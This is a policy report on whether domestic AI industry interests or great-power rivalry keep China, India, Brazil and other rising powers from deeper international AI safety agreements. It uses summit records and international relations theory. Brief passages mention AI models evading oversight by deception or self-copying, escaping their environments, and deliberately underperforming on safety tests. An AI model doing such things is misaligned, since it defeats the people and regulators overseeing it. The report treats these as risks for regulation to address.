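# Domestic Industry Interests as Obstacles to International AI Safety Agreements with Rising Powers

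## What rising powers are being asked to join, and what they have joined

Governments try to limit the dangers of advanced and military AI through international declarations, treaties and standing bodies, which political scientists collectively call a regime. Most of the AI safety regime dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and heads of government started to take an interest. China, India, Brazil and several other countries have joined some of these agreements but not others, and nearly all the ones they have joined are voluntary.

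There are two main explanations for this. The first is that domestic companies and state-backed industries would lose from strict rules and keep their governments from accepting any. The second is that rivalry between states would prevent a serious agreement even if every company wanted one. A government that believes the first explanation would try to compensate foreign firms or win them over, while one that believes the second would put its effort into verification and bargaining between governments. Nobody appears to have tested the two explanations against each other for AI, so most of the evidence is indirect.

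### The terms

A rising power is a state whose economic and technological weight is growing relative to the established leaders. In this report, the term mainly refers to China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Turkey. State-linked industry means the firms that such a state owns, funds, directs or depends on, including arms makers and "national champions" in technology.

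A blocking coalition is a group of domestic actors that together can stop their government from joining an agreement or carrying it out. The clearest attempt at something like this in AI was in Europe. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although France itself had proposed such rules about 18 months earlier. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The rules still passed in some form, so the attempt to block them did not fully succeed.

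The depth of an agreement is how much it requires a state to change what it would otherwise do. A promise to keep talking is shallow, while a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, with foreign inspectors in the data centre, would be very deep. Firms have little reason to fight a shallow declaration because it puts no burden on them. A government's signature on one is therefore weak evidence that its industry would not obstruct a deeper agreement, and a refusal to sign is weak evidence that industry was the cause.

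A state that signs a treaty announces that it intends to join, but it accepts the obligations only when it ratifies, usually after a vote in parliament. Even then, it may not comply. A blocking coalition would normally get its chance at ratification, because that is when a government needs other people's consent. Summit declarations don't require ratification, only a minister's agreement to the text.

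China fits the definition of a rising power less comfortably than the others do. It qualifies because its weight is still growing relative to that of the United States, but in AI it looks more like a second established power. Kraus notes that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 sparked record losses in the stock of Nvidia, the American chip company, and China now founds international AI bodies as well as responding to invitations from others. The label is still useful as long as one doesn't generalise from China to the rest. China has firms near the frontier that strict limits would hurt, and it is also America's direct rival. Industry interests and rivalry therefore both predict Chinese reluctance, so that reluctance alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Brazil and Indonesia are not rivals of the United States in that sense, so their choices are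 more informative than their size in AI would suggest.

### The instruments on offer

The best-known part of the regime is a series of summits, the first of which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants, including all seven rising powers. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control over systems that don't follow human intent. In the declaration, which is not binding, they agreed only to study the risks together and build policies at home, and accepted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

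The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer than any other to defining how much risk is too much, though its commitments were voluntary. The leaders' document, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), came from ten countries and the EU, none of them a rising power. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed on a second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the other was evading human oversight, for instance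 by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

China took part in the Seoul AI summit but did not sign the governments' commitment on severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended, but gives no reason why China is not among the signatories. A day earlier, 16 AI companies, including at least one from China, had signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which they would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. That a Chinese company signed a safety pledge when its government did not fits a little awkwardly with the idea that firms hold the state back. But this is weak evidence, since the companies' pledge was voluntary and the two texts asked for different things.

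The Paris summit in February 2025, which France and India chaired together, shifted the focus of the talks. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) has 58 countries among its signatories. Their priorities were access to AI, open models, jobs, energy and avoiding market concentration. A footnote limits the text to civilian uses. The English version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published contains no proposals on the thresholds from Seoul. The signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

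The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the fourth, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration drew by far the most endorsements, from 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), but it is the least substantive of the four summits' texts. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety". Where it addresses risk, the participants recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks that enable innovation.

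A second strand is technical. In 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government offices that test models and study how to test them. Japan and Singapore had institutes too by the Seoul summit, according to the UK government. Later that year, the United States announced an international network of institutes. Kraus's account of the network and its institutes mentions Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the EU, but no rising power. Members share methods but take on no binding obligations. Two of the founding members have since shifted focus somewhat. The British office became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

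Only one instrument, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is a binding treaty with rules about AI. The Council is a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, and it has no date of entry into force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, if the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is correct.

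The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable a model may be. Each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles to private actors directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Kraus notes that the United States had sought exemptions for private companies before it signed. None of the seven rising powers has signed, not even Turkey, which is a member of the Council of Europe.

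The United Nations has two further bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can talk. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to starting both, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025. Neither can impose a rule on a member state. Both belong to the UN as a whole, so there is no separate list of countries that have joined.

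China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, but on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty and reports that foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China. The founders included Brazil, Russia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and Gokce (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The stated aims are broad, such as making AI "safe, fair and beneficial" and promoting its orderly development. The agreement may bind members to the organisation's procedures, but none of its reported terms would restrict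 what developers build. For states other than China, joining also means choosing which countries to associate with, and their reasons for joining or staying out vary considerably.

The newest instrument includes only the United States and China. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence." The next meeting is due by November. The White House also announced a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. As described, the agreement is a shallow commitment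 to talk, but it connects the two governments whose consent any serious limit on frontier AI would need.

The same two governments are in conflict over chips. US export controls forbid the sale of the most powerful processors for training and running AI models to certain countries, above all China, without a US government licence. Washington introduced the main set of controls in October 2022 and has revised it repeatedly since. The rules also cover much of the machinery for making advanced chips and some products that foreign companies make with American technology. Kraus describes the Biden administration's expansion of the controls as a way to curb Chinese AI. China has no say in these controls, but they affect how Beijing would see an agreement to limit computing power, because a rival is already trying to limit its supply.

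### Who has joined

The entries below come from the official lists of participants and signatories, except those for WAICO and the US-China dialogue, which come from press reports. "Not named" does not rule out that a country joined WAICO, because the reports name only some of the twelve Asian founders.

| Instrument | China | India | Brazil | Indonesia | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Turkey | United States |
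|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
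| Council of Europe convention, open since 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Signed, not ratified |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party | Yes |

The Paris row uses the Élysée's list of 11 February 2025, which has 60 entries. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, so a few may have joined late. The "no" entries for Saudi Arabia and Turkey are therefore a little less certain than the rest.

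Each of the seven has joined at least one text. There is some sign that rising powers are less willing to join texts with more substance. China and Brazil are both missing from the Seoul ministerial statement, which has the most definite plans about dangerous capabilities of any summit text, and both endorsed the much less substantial New Delhi statement. But five other rising powers signed in Seoul, and China had accepted language about catastrophic harm at Bletchley six months earlier. Brazil may be missing only because it sent no minister. With so few texts, and hardly any that require much of signatories, the pattern is weak evidence for any theory.

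No binding treaty limiting frontier AI is open for signature. The Council of Europe convention is about rights, WAICO's agreement sets up an organisation, and the summit texts are voluntary. Nobody has offered China or India a treaty that would cap training runs or admit inspectors, so neither government has rejected one. The claim that China "refuses" strict AI rules is therefore partly a prediction. It may well be a good one, but the evidence for it has to come from how these governments treat their AI companies at home and how they responded to treaties on weapons, chemicals or tobacco that required substantial concessions.

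Established powers refuse too. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, although China and India did. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the statement called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Britain had started the series of summits 15 months earlier. At the Paris meeting, the American vice president, JD Vance, argued that restrictions on AI development would paralyse a very promising technology. Four months later, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". A year after Paris, the United States and Britain endorsed the text issued in New Delhi.

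The United States declined even a text as mild as the one in Paris, so being a latecomer with an industry to protect can't fully explain why countries stay out. Whatever keeps China out of deeper commitments may be keeping the United States out as well. The US refusal doesn't settle whether industry interests or geopolitical competition is the right explanation, because the United States has both large AI companies and a contest with China. Kraus puts the Trump administration's influence first among the causes of the wider retreat from safety, then lists geopolitical competition and industry pressure side by side.

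## The liberal case that domestic industry blocks agreement

The idea that companies keep their governments out of strict AI agreements comes from liberal international relations theory, which explains what states do by what domestic groups want. "Liberal" here does not refer to liberal politics, and the theory applies to dictatorships as well as democracies. In its best-known version, Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), the basic actors in world politics are individuals and private groups, most of whom defend what they already own more strongly than they pursue new gains. A state represents some of these groups better than others, and its officials set the state's goals according to the interests of the groups it represents better. How states treat each other then depends largely on whether their goals are compatible.

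Moravcsik uses "preferences" narrowly, to mean a state's basic ranking of outcomes, which it would keep whatever its rivals did. If a state spends more on weapons because an adversary has armed, its preferences haven't changed, and realism (the view that states act mainly on power and security) explains the spending well enough. If it spends more because new rulers are committed to conquering territory, its preferences have changed, and liberal theory explains the spending better. If Beijing rejected a cap on computing power because Chinese AI developers would lose money, that would support the liberal account. If it rejected the cap because American export controls had convinced it that Washington would use any agreement to keep China behind, that would support the realist account.

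The industry explanation is also narrower than the theory behind it. Moravcsik allows for preferences based on national identity and ideas about legitimate government, as well as economic interests. A government might refuse foreign inspectors because its most influential supporters regard inspection as a humiliation. Liberal theory can explain that refusal even if no company lobbied for it. Showing that industry is the obstacle requires evidence that firms would lose from the agreement and that the government resists it for that reason.

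### Why a few large losers can win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. If a policy benefits millions of people, each of them gets the benefit whether or not they helped bring it about, so most leave the work to others. A large company may gain so much from defeating the policy that paying for the whole campaign against it is worthwhile.

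Suppose an AI agreement would cost five developers $1 billion each and be worth $20 to each of 500 million people. The total benefit is $10 billion, twice the total cost. But hardly anyone will spend a week lobbying for $20, while each developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat the agreement and still come out ahead. The real imbalance is probably worse, because many of the people who would benefit live in other countries or haven't been born yet, and nobody can identify the people an averted disaster would have killed.

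Research on trade fits this fairly well. According to Moravcsik, industries demand protection most strongly when they are uncompetitive or have made investments they can't easily put to another use. He adds that firms with large foreign investments and strong exports tend to favour openness, so whether a large company opposes an international agreement depends on how it makes its money.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

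A negotiator has to reach a deal that foreign governments will accept and then get it approved at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this a two-level game and defines a country's win-set as all the agreements that would get the necessary approval from its domestic groups. Governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Domestic groups have to accept or reject the deal as it stands, because any amendment would reopen the talks with the other side.

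The size of a win-set depends partly on how bad having no agreement would be. Groups that would do well without one have little reason to compromise. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains, and gave the United States as his example. If he was right, China's win-set should shrink as the country learns to make its own advanced chips.

Putnam's main case was the 1978 Bonn summit, where domestic politics helped produce an agreement. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to remove controls on its oil prices. The governments carried out nearly all of the package. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the promised policy but couldn't get it past domestic opponents. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt,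 acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam concludes that the governments probably wouldn't have adopted these policies without foreign pressure, and that the pressure wouldn't have worked without supporters inside each government.

An AI agreement might need such supporters inside China, India or Brazil, and some could be companies. But Putnam warns that foreign pressure can cause a backlash, especially if it comes from a country the public sees as an adversary. American pressure is therefore less promising with Beijing than it was with Bonn.

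According to a summary by the bookseller Powell's, Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) makes a stronger claim. She assumes that in every state at least two actors, such as a legislature and an executive, share power over decisions. An agreement creates winners and losers at home, and in her model the contest among domestic actors ultimately determines how far states cooperate, more than fear of cheating or worry about relative gains (what a state gains compared with its rival). Etel Solingen has applied similar reasoning to nuclear restraint, and Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger have applied it to climate policy.

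Not all of these writers put domestic politics first. Putnam thought it fruitless to debate whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse, and answered "Both, sometimes." In a later reply to his critic Beate Jahn, Moravcsik described his conclusion as modest. He considered liberal theory promising and in some respects more fundamental than realism, but left future research to establish how much it explains.

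### A worked example

Suppose a rising power and a foreign government are negotiating AI limits on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt to frontier development). The foreign government will accept 4 or more. The rising power's government would accept up to 6, but its AI industry would accept only up to 3.

If industry has no veto, the governments can agree on any level from 4 to 6. If it does have one, the rising power can offer 3 at most and there is no deal. In general, a deal at level *s* is possible only if

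*F* ≤ *s* ≤ min(*G*, *I*),

where *F* is the lowest level that the foreign side will accept, *G* is the highest that the rising power's government will accept, and *I* is the highest that its industry will accept.

The foreign side could then offer a side payment, which is money, technology or market access given to a party so that it accepts a deal it would otherwise refuse. If the payment raises industry's ceiling from 3 to 5, a deal becomes possible between 4 and 5. The foreign side could also lower its own minimum to 3 and offer nothing, but the agreement would be weaker. This may be one reason so many international AI agreements are shallow.

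Now suppose the government itself will accept no limit stricter than 3, because it fears that stricter limits would leave it weaker than its rival, while its companies would accept 7. There is again no deal, and from the outside the failure looks the same as before.

| Situation | Foreign minimum | Government's ceiling | Industry's ceiling | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry has no veto | 4 | 6 | Irrelevant | 4 to 6 |
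| Industry has a veto | 4 | 6 | 3 | None |
| Industry has a veto and receives a side payment | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Government stops at 3 for security reasons | 4 | 3 | 7 | None |
| Same, and industry receives a side payment | 4 | 3 | 9 | None |

A failed negotiation alone is therefore not evidence for either explanation. Moravcsik accuses Joseph Grieco, a realist, of ignoring this problem in a study of trade talks. Grieco counted failures as evidence that states worried about relative gains, without checking whether protected industries had lobbied against a deal. The same criticism applies to anyone who blames industry without checking for security fears.

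Cases in which only one of the ceilings moves would be more informative. If a government accepted stricter limits after its firms received compensation, while its relations with its rival stayed the same, industry was probably the obstacle. If it accepted them after relations improved or inspectors found a better way to detect cheating, security was more likely the obstacle. This test can still mislead when the government and industry both stop at 3, because compensating the firms then achieves nothing even though they were also an obstacle.

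France's reversal on the EU's AI Act, which followed the rise of Mistral, comes closer to testing the liberal case than any failed treaty does. France's security situation does not seem to have changed as much over the same period, although ChatGPT's release also changed how every government thought about AI.

Negotiators' claims about their domestic constraints aren't very reliable. Putnam distinguishes involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it can't get approval at home, from voluntary defection, in which it could comply but prefers to cheat. He points out that outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, since a negotiator can always claim that domestic opposition made compliance impossible. A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that could win approval at home, also helps in bargaining because the other side has to make a better offer to satisfy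 a difficult parliament or industry. Governments that aren't constrained at home therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much trouble their companies would cause.

### Vetoes without a vote

One objection is that China's leaders don't face a ratification vote they might lose. Chinese companies can't block a treaty by persuading legislators to reject it, and it isn't clear how else they could.

Putnam defines ratification to include any domestic process, formal or informal, that a government needs to approve or implement a deal. In Japan in 1930, for example, officials interpreted the constitution as giving the military a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. He also considers a debtor government that promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund but needs the cooperation of labour unions, which withhold it. The unions have no vote on the deal, but they can stop it from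 working. Political scientists call an actor whose consent is needed to change policy a veto player, and the unions are an informal one.

The Chinese equivalents might be ministries, the army, state-owned companies or provincial governments. Moravcsik also counts informal ties as a form of representation. He argues that rulers in some authoritarian states favour people with family, bureaucratic or business links to them. A well-connected chip maker could then have more influence in a dictatorship than in a democracy, where the government would also listen to unions and consumer groups.

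This answer shows that industry could have a veto in China, but not that it does. Putnam thought that leaders who are free from domestic pressure have larger win-sets and can reach agreements more easily. An entrenched dictatorship can't very credibly claim that its domestic groups forbid a deal. Industry can therefore block a treaty only if its allies are among the few people whose consent the leadership needs.

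The theory can also be stretched until it explains everything. Moravcsik allows that, in an extreme case, a state might represent a single tyrant. If a dictator rejected an AI treaty because he personally wanted military supremacy, a liberal theorist could still call this a domestic preference. The claim about industry is easier to test because it implies that the government's position would change if the firms' losses disappeared.

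### Who would lose from strict AI rules

Strict agreements would probably rely on licences for large models, limits on computing power (often called compute) and inspections. The table shows how these would affect the main groups, whose interests are inferred from how each makes money or gains influence.

| Group | Main losses | Possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Delayed releases, cancelled training runs, and trade secrets exposed to inspectors | Protection from new competitors that can't afford a licence |
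| Chip makers | Fewer sales to large training projects, and the cost of building monitoring into chips | Orders for new chips if the rules make old ones unusable |
| Cloud providers | Customers who don't want to identify themselves, and the cost of shutdown systems | More business if developers may train only in approved data centres |
| Arms makers | Secrecy about military systems, and sales of any weapons that the rules restrict | Little, unless a rival's limits reduce the threat to their own programmes |
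| Local governments | Investment, jobs, tax revenue and prestige | A share of the approved data centres |

All three measures would affect developers, but a compute limit would hurt some more than others. If every country adopted the same limit, the leading developers would lose the most, because their competitors could catch up to it. Chinese companies that already train good models with less compute might prefer such a limit to an open-ended race against richer American companies. They could support that part of a treaty and still object strongly to inspections, which would show outsiders how they train their models.

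Arms makers are probably the hardest group to compensate, since inspections threaten the secrecy of what they sell. Governments can avoid their powerful opposition by leaving military systems out of an agreement, as they did in the Paris statement, but states could then continue dangerous work in military laboratories. Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers might also move their most sensitive projects there.

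Side payments would have to reach the right groups. Putnam argues that negotiators should judge a side payment by how much it improves the chances of ratification, not by its total value to the country. Suppose Washington offered to relax its export controls in return for Chinese limits on AI. Chinese developers and cloud providers would get better processors, so their ceilings might rise. Chinese chip makers would face new competition from Nvidia in a market the controls currently protect, so their ceilings might fall. They could then oppose the agreement even if the offer were very valuable to China as a whole.

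Most companies in India, Brazil and Indonesia use or adapt existing AI models, so they have less to lose from limits on frontier training than companies that build the largest systems. Some would suffer if limits made the best models more expensive or delayed their release. But if industry is the main obstacle, and firms there have as much influence as firms in China, these countries should be more willing than China to accept limits on the largest training runs. They might still resist rules that raised the cost of ordinary products.

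Firms that would benefit from regulation may not campaign hard for it. An established developer gains from licensing only if the rules keep competitors out without slowing its own work too much, and it can't know whether they will until officials have written them. Testing companies and insurers could gain customers, but much of that business doesn't exist yet. Olson's argument suggests that companies with existing investments would organise first.

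### A strict treaty under Chinese conditions

*A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group Control.AI, describes roughly the kind of treaty that would cause a political fight over these losses. It begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Governments would ban systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators could stop a training run, prosecute staff and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

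China's regulators lack the independence the proposal requires. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology enforce AI rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow Party priorities. Officials under pressure from industry or their superiors might let a developer understate the size of a training run, and later accept tests in which a model had deliberately underperformed. Each concession could be fairly small, but together they might allow a company to exceed the treaty's limits unnoticed.

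Regulators may not need to be independent, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out inspections in China's civil nuclear industry alongside Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries, and the arrangement has worked reasonably well. A treaty could require competent regulators and outside inspection without requiring independence from the Party. AI would be harder to supervise, however, because a nuclear power station is much easier to find than a training run spread across several data centres.

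Local governments could undermine an agreement even if national regulators were honest. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by underreporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. AI companies have local protectors too. Anhui province supports the speech-technology company iFlytek, for example, and Guizhou has built up a cloud computing industry. A province that depended on one developer might warn it before an inspection or help it pass a safety test.

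The pollution campaign is good evidence that local interests can undermine a policy Beijing wants, but weaker evidence that they can defeat it. The central government eventually sent its own inspection teams, bypassing the local authorities, and enforcement improved. Beijing could do the same for AI if it cared enough.

Developers might also evade the rules without any official's help. The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect data and interfere with competitors, and its internal oversight bodies were too weak to stop it. An AI developer could buy chips on the grey market, train several models, each just below the licensing threshold, and try to combine them into a more capable one, though it's unclear how well this would work. A simpler method is to train a smaller model and give it more computing power when it answers questions, which can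 greatly improve its performance without counting towards a limit on training. Companies anywhere could do this, so it's more a weakness of compute limits than a Chinese problem.

Weak regulators, local protection and corporate evasion would all damage a treaty after China had signed it. If Beijing sincerely wanted to comply, the result would be involuntary defection. These problems don't show that industry would prevent Beijing from signing. A company that expects to get around the rules has less reason to fight them, so industry influence could even make it easier to get China to sign. Foreign governments would presumably notice the risk of evasion and demand more intrusive inspections, which companies might then resist.

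The largest obstacle to a treaty like the one proposed in *A Narrow Path* is probably each national government's own calculation of what it would lose by leaving. While China depends on foreign chips and export markets, sanctions for breaking an agreement could hurt it badly. As it becomes more self-sufficient, it has less to lose. The United States is already in a stronger position to leave and may be the bigger obstacle for now. If either government secretly supported a laboratory outside the rules, the other would have good reason to do the same.

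A problem for the liberal case is that even if companies were compensated, both governments might still decide that reaching powerful AI first was worth more than anything the treaty offered. Access to advanced chips and a guaranteed share of the profits from a safe system could make staying in the treaty more attractive, but those benefits would have to outweigh each government's fear that the other was cheating.

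## The realist case that rivalry blocks agreement

Realists start from the fear that the other side will cheat. No authority above states can enforce a treaty, a condition political scientists call anarchy, so a government has to protect itself if its partner breaks a promise. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that anarchy pushes states towards similar behaviour whatever their domestic politics. Even when a deal would benefit both sides, each state has to consider which would benefit more, because its partner could later use the extra gain against it.

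John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) names cheating and relative gains as the two main obstacles to cooperation. Mearsheimer thought cheating was especially dangerous in military affairs, where new weapons can shift the balance of power too quickly for the victim to retaliate. He accepted that rivals sometimes cooperate, but thought international institutions mostly reflect the existing distribution of power.

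Better inspections might reduce the fear of cheating, but they wouldn't remove the worry about relative gains. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco criticised liberal institutionalists, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation difficult but believed that institutions could help states overcome it. (Their school is different from Moravcsik's.) Grieco wrote, as quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), that a state "will decline to join, will leave, or will sharply limit its commitment" if it expects its partners to gain more, even if it gives up large gains of its own. On this view, China or the United States might refuse a limit on computing power even if both would benefit and each was certain the other would comply.

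### Relative gains in numbers

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is how much a state values an outcome, *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its rival's payoff and *k* is how much it cares about the gap between the two payoffs. Grieco assumed that *k* is always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose that without a deal, a rising power and the leading state would each get 2. Joint safety research would give the rising power 3 and the leader 5, perhaps because the leader has more products to use it in. The rising power values no deal at 2, since there is no gap. It values the deal at 3 − *k*(5 − 3), or 3 − 2*k*, so it accepts only if *k* is below 0.5. The leader accepts whatever its *k* is, because it gains both in absolute terms and relative to its rival.

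Now suppose the leader is already ahead. Without a deal it gets 5 and the follower gets 2, while a cap on computing power would give them 4 and 3. The leader compares 5 + 3*k* with 4 + *k* and refuses. The follower compares 2 − 3*k* with 3 − *k* and accepts. Realism therefore doesn't always predict that the rising power will refuse. The leader has more reason than the follower to object to a rule that would narrow its lead.

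That leader would refuse even if it did not care about the gap, because the cap leaves it one point worse off. A fairer test of Grieco's idea is a cap that also averts a shared danger and so benefits both sides, giving the leader 6 points and the follower 5. The leader then compares 5 + 3*k* without the cap to 6 + *k* with it, and still refuses if *k* is above 0.5.

| Proposal | Payoffs without a deal (leader, rising power) | Payoffs with the deal (leader, rising power) | Leader | Rising power |
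|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research that helps the leader more | 2, 2 | 5, 3 | Accepts | Accepts only if *k* < 0.5 |
| Cap that narrows the lead | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Cap that narrows the lead and averts a shared danger | 5, 2 | 6, 5 | Accepts only if *k* < 0.5 | Accepts |

Nobody can observe *k*, so a realist could explain any refusal by saying that *k* must have been high, much as a liberal theorist could call any refusal a domestic preference. But *k* should depend on the partner much more than a company's losses do. A given cap would cost Chinese developers about the same whether the United States or Brazil had proposed it. If China accepted limits alongside Brazil that it refused alongside the United States, and the limits were equally costly to its firms, that would be fairly good evidence that rivalry caused the refusal.

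Lieshout found a different problem in Grieco's argument, which leaves out what happens if there is no deal. In his example, a state would gain 25 from cooperating and its partner would gain 60. With *k* at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should apparently cooperate. But under Grieco's own rule, it should refuse because its partner gains more. Neither answer is reliable unless we know what the state would face without a deal. For example, a state facing certain destruction by an enemy will join an alliance that helps its ally far more than itself.

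Likewise, a government that expected unrestrained AI development to end in catastrophe would put a very low value on having no deal, and might accept a treaty that favoured its rival. Beijing or Washington could therefore refuse a treaty simply because it doubts the danger, even without much industry pressure or a high *k*.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight when both would do better by agreeing in advance to the likely result and avoiding the losses of war. One explanation he gives is a commitment problem. Two states may find terms that both prefer to fighting today, but if the balance of power is going to shift, the state that grows stronger will have no reason to keep those terms later. Its rival foresees this and rejects even a sincere offer.

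An AI agreement would face this problem on both sides. Suppose the United States slowed its developers down in return for a Chinese promise not to overtake them. If Chinese companies caught up, Beijing would have less reason to keep the promise. If Washington instead promised China a share of the profits from a safe and very powerful system, nobody could force the United States to pay once it had the system. Compensating companies wouldn't solve either problem, because each government is worried about what the other will want in ten years.

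Fearon's later *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) is less pessimistic in one respect, because states in his model can limit military competition, though only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Arming to deter an attack is expensive, which makes the existing peace less valuable to the state that arms. Its rival then has more to fear from it and needs more arms of its own. This can happen even if neither state is unsure about the other's intentions, so friendly dialogue alone wouldn't necessarily stop it.

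### What inspectors might see

Inspection is the obvious remedy for cheating. If one state let the other's inspectors go anywhere at any time, secret arming would be impossible, neither would need to trust the other, and both would save the cost of an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states don't use inspection more because inspectors who can prove compliance may also learn things that would help their government win a war.

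In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other wants to stop it. The first state will comply only if the reward for complying, weighted by its chance of losing that reward, is worth at least as much as the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, and with the symbols renamed, the condition is

[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *c*,

where *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *m* is the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is the most the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is what successful cheating would gain and *c* is the cost of trying. If *p* is 0.2, *S* is 30, *G* is 100 and *c* is 2, monitoring has to detect cheating at least half the time. If the secret programme has a 0.3 chance of success instead, the required detection rate rises to about 90 percent.

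That sets a minimum level of access for inspectors. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. This is a second commitment problem, because the inspecting state can't credibly promise to ignore what it has seen. A deal that relies on inspection is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspection posed no risk to the inspected state's security, Coe and Vaynman find that the two states in their model would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They examine this trade-off in Iraq before 2003, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

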